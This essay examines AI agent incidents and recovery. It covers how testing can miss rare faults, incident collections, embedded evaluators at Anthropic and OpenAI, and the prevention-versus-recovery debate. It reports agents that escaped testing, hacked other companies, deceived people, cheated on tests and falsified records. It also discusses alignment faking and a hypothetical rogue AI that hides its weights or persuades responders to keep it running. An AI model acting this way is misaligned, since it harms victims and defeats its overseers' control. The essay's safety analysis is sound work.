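A fault that appears in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a team that changed nothing could still pass a 100-run test.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that one run is clean | Chance that 100 runs are clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 90% | 0.003% | 29 |
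| 1% of runs | 99% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.9% | 90% | 2,995 |

Even the rarest of these faults would cause about ten mistakes a month in an agent that handles 10,000 monthly requests. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are misspelled names, but not if they are deleted databases. To prevent deletions, limiting the agent's permissions makes more sense than running another thousand tests.

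The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. If the agent confuses firms only when they have similar names, a thousand requests with distinctive names will not reveal the fault. The team should therefore recreate the conditions of the incident, vary them, and rerun the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

### What the public records count

Most organisations have too few serious incidents to learn much from their own. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses, which investigators can study one by one or together. Public records of AI incidents are much less systematic.

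The 44 incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* are cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. An honest mistake like the Harlow email would not qualify. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from published documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the 18 because they looked the most interesting in a quick review.

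At least 21 of the 44 incidents on METR's list involve Anthropic's Claude models. METR took those 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of new models, and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more about its models' misbehaviour, in which case using the list to rank companies would penalise them for being open.

In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR has since found falsified transcripts at OpenAI, which makes that conclusion less reassuring.

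Other collections start from different material:

| Collection | Where its cases come from | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list | Its own tests, company documents and anonymous reports | Honest mistakes, and anything companies did not notice or share |
| The Loss of Control Observatory's 698 cases | Transcripts that users posted online | Agents inside companies, and failures that users did not notice or post |
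| The OECD's monitor | News articles, which software sorts | Incidents that reporters never heard about |
| The AI Incident Database | Published reports, which people submit and editors review | Private incidents and most near misses |

Classification can also make incident counts misleading. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* mentions unauthorised access to Hugging Face and Modal, but classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident. The AI-written explanation is that the articles showed no "realized harm". Breaking into a company's servers would count as harm under most definitions, so anyone counting only the monitor's incidents would leave out one of the most serious cases of the year.

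None of these collections can provide an incident rate (incidents divided by tasks that agents carried out), because they count only some incidents and nobody publishes the number of tasks. The Observatory's 698 cases would mean a rate of one in a thousand if they came from 698,000 tasks, but one in a million if they came from 698 million. A count could also rise because more people are using agents, or because posting about agents' failures has become popular.

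A company could estimate its incident rate by checking a random sample of tasks. If reviewers found three incidents in 10,000 tasks, the true rate would probably be between about one and nine in 10,000. Results from different companies would be comparable only if the companies defined incidents the same way. Shared incident records are useful for learning what can go wrong, and a single well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

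### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that AI companies systematically track incidents in which agents violated human intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

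Investigators would first establish what the agents did, under which conditions and safeguards, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also assess whether the agents would have gone further in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour, such as a training run that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned changes would remove that cause.

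For this, investigators would need access to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and check whether the behaviour still develops. If agents trained without the tasks that rewarded exploiting the test system did not attack it, those tasks would be a likely cause. But retraining a large model is expensive, and a smaller substitute might behave differently.

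METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry. Its own work with Redwood Research on the July incident was closer to a narrower inquiry than a full investigation.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. METR examined both companies' evidence on misalignment. On 20 October, it published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings.

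Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions in the team's reports but cannot veto them.

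In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

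In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so she wants companies to publish the evidence as well as the assessors' verdicts. Outsiders could then challenge a mistaken interpretation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which test how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says the same about its own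 access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, for six people | No veto. Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose whether they mattered |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a test of its monitors planned | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
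| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training records, for six people over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions. No results on models that only OpenAI uses |
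| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's study at OpenAI comes closest to what METR proposed in July, because METR can run saved versions of the model and set its own priorities within the agreed training run. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because an internal model caused most of the damage in July. It will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see those results.

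Apollo Research also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help investigators find their blind spots. She also objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

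Staff messages would be important in investigating an incident like July's, because an assessor who read only transcripts and training records might never learn of the warnings staff missed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to publicly explain limits on its access an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon used that right when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to answer its main questions.

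Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. A finding that staff ignored an alert is of little help to attackers, so there is less reason to delay publishing it.

### How aviation investigates accidents

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate air accidents without an invitation. It can inspect the wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the agency that regulates them. Manufacturers take part because the Board needs their expertise, but the Board chooses the questions and writes the conclusions.

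Outside investigators of AI incidents have no comparable powers. Tech Policy Press notes that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what outside researchers learn. Government bodies can apply more pressure. midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman 16 questions about the breach and that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter. Congress can subpoena a company that refuses to answer, but it has no permanent staff of investigators who know how to rerun a model or search its training data.

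Aviation also protects people who report problems. NASA runs a confidential system where pilots and others can report their own mistakes, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The NTSB's conclusions cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer report a near miss without creating evidence for a later lawsuit, while victims could still sue using the original logs.

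The comparison with aviation is imperfect because AI incidents can be harder to notice than aircraft crashes. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had broken into another company. However, researchers can test an explanation for an AI incident by rerunning the model many times in a sealed environment, if its developer lets them, which crash investigators can't do with an aircraft.

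### The risk of asking for too much

As long as access is voluntary, a company can respond to demanding conditions by not inviting any outside assessors. It may also notice that openness attracts criticism. OpenAI faced a week of complaints about the narrow access in its pilot, which a developer with no outside assessors would have avoided. Assessors feel this pressure too, as METR acknowledged in its report on the July incident.

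So far, public pressure seems to have increased access. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed researchers and after Anthropic committed to a similar programme. OpenAI still went ahead with a pilot, though on narrower terms, and Apollo plans to publish its reports despite the dispute. But these programmes are only weeks old, and a company might grant less access after a damaging report.

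A law could make investigations compulsory after serious incidents and let companies report near misses confidentially. Companies would then gain nothing by refusing investigators after a major breach and would have less to fear from sharing smaller failures. The two incidents that companies shared with METR anonymously suggest that some will share more when they aren't named.

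## Does alignment work neglect recovery?

Lessons from postmortems help improve prevention, which some critics think already gets nearly all the attention in AI safety. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature focuses "almost exclusively on alignment and prevention". This could mean that response and recovery get too few papers, too little money, too little preparation by companies, or too little coordination between institutions, and any of these could be true without the others.

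| Version of the claim | Evidence it would need | What its proponents supply |
|---|---|---|
| Too few papers | A count of papers on prevention and on recovery, with clear rules for sorting them | A list of ten works on response, but no count of the rest |
| Too little money | Budgets of laboratories, funders and governments | An economic argument about incentives, but no spending figures |
| Too little preparation by companies | Written plans, results of drills and measured recovery times | A reading of published safety policies, and one survey |
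| Too little coordination | A search for agreed contacts, shared procedures and joint exercises | A comparison with nuclear safety and public health, which have them |

The ten works that Gruetzemacher lists all date from 2025 or 2026, and five come from RAND, a US research organisation. That suggests a small, young field. But he is writing about catastrophes, so he leaves out research such as GoEX and AIR on repairing ordinary agent mistakes. Recovery may also need less new research than alignment does, because engineers had worked out backups and incident command long before AI agents existed, so a small share of papers would not prove neglect.

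Nobody has published the budgets that would settle the claim about money. Mengesha's 2026 conference paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies have weak incentives to pay for recovery and suggests that societies spend too little on AI safety in general. Recovery could therefore be underfunded even if prevention is not overfunded.

Mengesha finds that leading developers' safety policies set clear triggers for tightening safeguards and name who decides, but lack plans for less clear-cut events, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but then fails to improve itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms rated their own governance of autonomous agents as mature. Governance includes prevention, so this figure doesn't measure readiness to recover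 alone. PocketOS's badly placed backups and OpenAI's missed signals show poor preparation at two companies, but not how common it is.

The claim about coordination has the best support. Mengesha points out that the main organisations have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross sectors, no agreed route for escalating them, and little idea of how the others would react. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised only by chance that they were investigating the same incident, and the Paris Call sets no deadlines for sharing alerts.

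### Why companies may underprepare

Jackson bases his case for recovery on *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that in a complex system, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly connected, people have little time to respond, and some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Agents add fast, unpredictable actions to systems that are already complex and tightly connected.

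Jackson argues that if accidents are inevitable, companies and countries should judge AI by its net benefit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one firm adopts agents early, gains $100 million and loses $40 million to incidents, netting $60 million. A slower rival gains $80 million but loses only $10 million because it recovers well, so it nets $70 million. Jackson therefore treats resilience as a competitive advantage, and he thinks a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still do better in the long run.

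This gives companies a selfish reason to prepare, but Mengesha explains why it may not be enough. The company that prepares pays the costs, while many of the benefits go to others. Publicly committing to a response also limits what managers can do later. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which contributions collapsed when people did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate.

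The two arguments apply to different kinds of preparation. A company that buys a better backup gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a good reason to buy one once it understands the risk. It gains much less from warning its competitors about a new kind of failure, and doing so may attract criticism. Underinvestment is therefore probably worst in coordination between companies, where the evidence of a gap is also strongest.

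Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to close that gap. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger occurred.

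Suppose one scenario is a break-in by agents whose owner is unknown. The victim plans to publish a general account within five days. An AI developer plans to search its own records once it receives technical details. A reviewer reading both plans would see that nobody has agreed to send the developer those details, even though each plan looks sensible alone.

The registry could also make matters worse. Mengesha warns that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, or treat a filed plan as enough preparation. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems if they tested the people and equipment named in the plan.

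### When regaining control is costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher is concerned with much larger incidents. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI, removing the threat and recovering. No response plan will help if it is impossible, and the only option is to change the world beforehand so that control remains possible.

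He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, where people lose control for other reasons, such as many agents interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise. Accidental cases need circuit breakers that cut connections automatically and reset easily, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. Adversarial cases need deliberate escalation, with each step kept in place until people have checked that the threat is gone.

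| Class | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre affected | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, and AI tools that work against the rogue AI |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and divided national networks | Network shutdowns, loss of computing power, and an international response |
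| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, and separation of their infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A government should move up a class only when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the harm the new measures would cause. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

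Containment also has to last until responders remove the threat. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when governments begin lifting their restrictions. This scenario is speculative, but OpenAI has already faced a simpler form of the problem when agents left key material in its package store.

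Gruetzemacher wants to move cases from impossible to extremely costly by basing defences on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent AI could not get around. For example, hardware could stop robots from working unless a human-controlled system regularly renewed their permission. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack could bypass. Countries could also store food and medicine so that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown.

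He calls this work politically easier than slowing AI development. That seems right for some measures, such as circuit breakers and food reserves. But the full programme would need an exhaustive list of the ways control could become impossible, and he does not know which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures would also have to be adopted worldwide.

The taxonomy applies less well to everyday agent incidents. The PocketOS deletion was not a loss of control in this sense, and the July breach would be Class 0 at most because OpenAI stopped its agents without shutting down anyone else's infrastructure. Much of the proposed resilience work happens before an incident and limits what an AI can do, so another researcher could reasonably call it prevention.

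### Anticipation and resilience

Research on societal adaptation covers defences outside the AI model. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives three reasons for wanting them: powerful models are getting cheaper to build, users can remove or bypass safeguards, and many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, an AI that finds security flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

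The essay's example is an AI that writes convincing fraudulent emails aimed at particular people. Laws and better detection can discourage criminals from using it, which the essay calls avoidance. Spam filters and public warnings are defence, because they stop an email from causing harm. If someone still loses money, insurance or compensation can provide a remedy.

Only remedy is recovery in the usual sense. The essay's comparison with road safety is also about preventing crashes or injuries. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is good evidence for protecting people in more than one way, but weaker evidence for spending more on repair.

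In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes a more direct case for recovery. He contrasts anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. He thinks resilience is usually better, though he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, explain that anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful in many situations, such as money, knowledge, good communication and capable organisations. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of *Searching for Safety*, Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict the danger and know what to do about it.

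Agent incidents include both predictable and unexpected dangers. An agent with a powerful token might delete a database, which is easy to foresee, and the fix is to give it a narrower token. But few people would have predicted that agents would use a package store as a message board. For surprises like that, a company needs protected logs, isolated backups and staff with the authority to stop a run.

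Short objects that Wildavsky looks at the total benefits and harms to society but says little about who gains from trial and error and who suffers from the errors. When PocketOS's agent deleted its database, car rental companies and their customers bore part of the harm from an error that the software industry could learn from. Short also argues that scientists discovered many hazards through careful monitoring, which governments might not have supported if they had waited for harm.

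### The case for prevention first

Trial and error only works if people survive the error. Money cannot bring back a patient who dies because an agent gave the wrong dose. A more capable AI might also make the response itself fail by deleting backups, falsifying logs, copying itself elsewhere or persuading the responders to leave it running.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. According to a review in *India's World*, the book argues that people can still change today's AI systems, shut them down and study their failures, but will not be able to after superintelligence emerges. In their view, a failed attempt at alignment would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

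The book's supporting page *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the Titan submersible to explain why earlier incidents may not help. Its maker, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors and expected them to give warning before it failed. In January 2018, its director of marine operations told managers that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company did not recognise this as an emergency and made several more deep dives. In June 2023, the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

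Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warnings are of little use without a theory of what they mean, and that AI researchers do not have one. They compare AI alignment with alchemy in 1100, when an alchemist could propose half a dozen ways to turn lead into gold, but the field was so immature that none would have worked. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that none of the difficulties he describes would be beyond human science if people had a hundred years to work on them.

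OpenAI's missed signals support part of this argument, but after the breach the company could examine its training records and interrupt further training. Titan's designers could also study wreckage, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody will be left to study a failure of superintelligence.

### How much can earlier failures teach?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that nobody can learn from their own extinction. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, he replies that people can still learn from smaller failures, such as catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. People have also got difficult things right the first time, including the moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. The value of this practice depends on how similar it is to the real event.

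Carlsmith also questions whether a single AI must ever become powerful enough to take over. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, one misaligned AI might never be able to defeat everyone else. He finds this harder to guarantee when many AIs could cooperate, or when several seek power at about the same time without coordinating.

In his treatment of that last possibility, recovery matters even in extreme cases. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people may have regained full control before the second escape, but if the two escape a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once. Faster recovery therefore reduces the chance that separate failures will add up to a catastrophe.

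In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), his defenders reply that he has never denied that people can learn from experiments, and that the question is whether they will learn enough before the attempt that matters. France, for example, learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, but was still defeated in 1940. Another commenter compares the problem to steering, where a system is lost if it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it.

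The dispute is therefore about how well lessons from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones, and nobody can measure that yet. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

The July incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI learned something about its training that could improve alignment, which suggests that learning from failure can work. But it learned this only after its first repair had failed, which suggests that learning this way can be too slow.

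Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, companies still need to recover from ordinary incidents. A car rental firm that pays for backups does not take money from alignment research. Recovery work competes with alignment research only where the same people or funds could go to either, such as when a laboratory assigns its researchers or a foundation chooses between grant applications.

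### A simple model of expected loss

A company can compare prevention and recovery with a simple calculation:

expected loss = probability of an incident × damage × share that cannot be recovered

The share of the damage that cannot be recovered should include the cost of the repair. If a company has a 2% chance each year of an incident that causes $10 million in damage, and it can recover half, its expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million × 0.5, or $100,000 a year.

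| Illustrative case | Probability | Unrecoverable share | Expected annual loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | None |
| Half the probability | 1% | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Half the unrecoverable share | 2% | 25% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Half of both | 1% | 25% | $25,000 | $75,000 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving either one saves the same amount. *Defense in depth*, an online reference entry, makes the same point about any set of defences whose risks multiply. The two savings are equal whether the probability starts at 40% or 0.4%. A company should therefore start with whichever term is cheaper to halve.

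Costs usually rise as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the first halving of either the probability or the unrecoverable share costs $10,000 and the second costs $30,000. Halving the probability twice would cost $40,000 and reduce the expected loss to $25,000. Halving each once would reduce it by the same amount for $20,000.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), reach a similar conclusion about much larger risks. They distinguish between preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making humanity resilient enough to survive a global one. They find it is usually best to divide the budget among all three.

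The result changes when none of the damage can be recovered. The invented company's expected loss is then $200,000. Halving the probability of the incident saves $100,000, while spending on recovery saves nothing. Human extinction is also unrecoverable, and the damage is so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability could be worth more than any improvement in repairing smaller incidents. Mengesha accepts that prevention dominates such calculations. But a response that stops a disaster before it causes extinction also reduces the probability of extinction.

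### When safeguards fail together

The model assumes that changing the probability of an incident does not change the unrecoverable share. This is often false, because a fault that lets an incident happen can also ruin the recovery.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. In their example, each of ten safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and disaster occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, so nine of the safeguards add nothing.

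Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques are cheap enough for developers to adopt easily: training a model on people's judgments, training it on an AI's judgments, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a model pretends to be aligned during training, and they share four other weaknesses. Only one of the seven techniques avoids the risk that a model behaves well in training but dangerously elsewhere. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgment instead of experiments.

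They conclude that a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of other techniques can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They do not discuss recovery, but the same reasoning supports some recovery methods. A backup that an agent cannot reach will survive whether or not the agent deceived its trainers. Asking the agent to repair its own damage, as AIR does, offers less protection, because the flaw that caused the harm may also undermine the repair.

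To put the problem in dollars, suppose a company's AI agent can sometimes delete its backups, and the company still has a 2% annual chance of a $10 million incident. In 80% of incidents, the agent cannot reach the backups, and only 10% of the damage is permanent. In the other 20%, it deletes the backups too, and all the damage is permanent.

A drill that restores an intact backup would suggest an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The real unrecoverable share is 28% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%), so the expected loss is $56,000. The company has two ways to reduce it:

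| Illustrative choice | Annual probability | Unrecoverable share | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 2% | 28% | $56,000 |
| Prevent every incident in which the backups would have survived | 0.4% | 100% | $40,000 |
| Move the backups out of the agent's reach | 2% | 10% | $20,000 |

The prevention measure removes four out of five incidents but less than a third of the expected loss, because the worst incidents remain. Moving the backups removes almost two-thirds of the expected loss, although it prevents no incidents. A company that judged safety only by the number of incidents would wrongly choose the prevention measure.

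Wildavsky saw the same limit in his own theory. He favoured systems with spare parts and backups, but Short notes that he did so only if a part and its backup fail independently. The two may fail together in complex, tightly connected systems.

### Does good recovery encourage reckless deployment?

A company that can undo an agent's mistakes may take more risks. Some of that extra risk is intended, since a reliable undo lets people give an agent useful work that would otherwise be too dangerous. But a company can also take on so much risk that it loses the safety it gained.

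In the first invented case, better backups might cut the unrecoverable share from 50% to 10% and the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. If managers then gave the agent so much more access that the annual chance of an incident rose from 2% to 10%, the expected loss would return to $100,000, and the company would expect an incident every ten years instead of every fifty.

A company's customers could be worse off even if the company is not. Backups restore the company's data, but they do not undo a customer's missed journey or the leak of a customer's address. If most of the permanent harm falls on other people, the company may consider only its own smaller losses and expand the agent's access too far. Making companies pay for harm to others would help, although Short notes that lawsuits over slow-developing injuries have neither deterred companies nor compensated victims well.

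Better recovery can also make people more careful. If staff know that pausing an agent will not lose a week's work, they have less reason to ignore an alert. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can withstand it.

No public study seems to have measured whether companies give agents more access after improving their backups, so it is unclear how these effects balance. Researchers could compare the permissions similar companies grant before and after one of them adopts a better undo system. Until there is evidence, a company can reduce the danger by relaxing approval rules only for actions it has practised reversing. A tested database restore might justify letting an agent edit records without approval, but not email customers' data to people outside the company.

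### Which parts belong to alignment research?

Some alignment researchers already include correction in their work. Dung and Mai follow an existing distinction between "forward alignment", which tries to make a system safe through training and design, and "backward alignment", which limits the harm from imperfectly aligned systems through methods such as monitoring and adversarial testing. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment research blog, proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix misalignment, even if nobody has solved alignment.

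If that work counts as recovery, alignment research does not entirely neglect the subject. But an essay does not show how much a company spends on it, and finding a misaligned model before release is closer to prevention than to repairing harm.

Many recovery tasks also don't need alignment researchers. Database engineers know how to restore a table, and lawyers know when to notify a regulator. Alignment researchers' skills are scarce and would be better used to help find out why a model was looking for security flaws, whether retraining has removed the tendency, and whether a contained model is hiding anything.

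These questions are about eradication, the stage where a gap in research would matter most. Without good answers, a company can restore every file and then restart an agent that will do the same thing again, as OpenAI did when it resumed its evaluations in July.

Researchers could test how well developers remove the cause of an incident. One team would train a model to misbehave in a particular way and stage an incident in a sealed environment. A second team, given a deadline and only the records that a real company keeps, would have to identify the cause, change the model and decide whether to restart it. The first team would then check whether the fault was gone, using tasks the second team had never seen. Results from several laboratories would show whether developers can fix the cause, which a count of papers on recovery cannot show.
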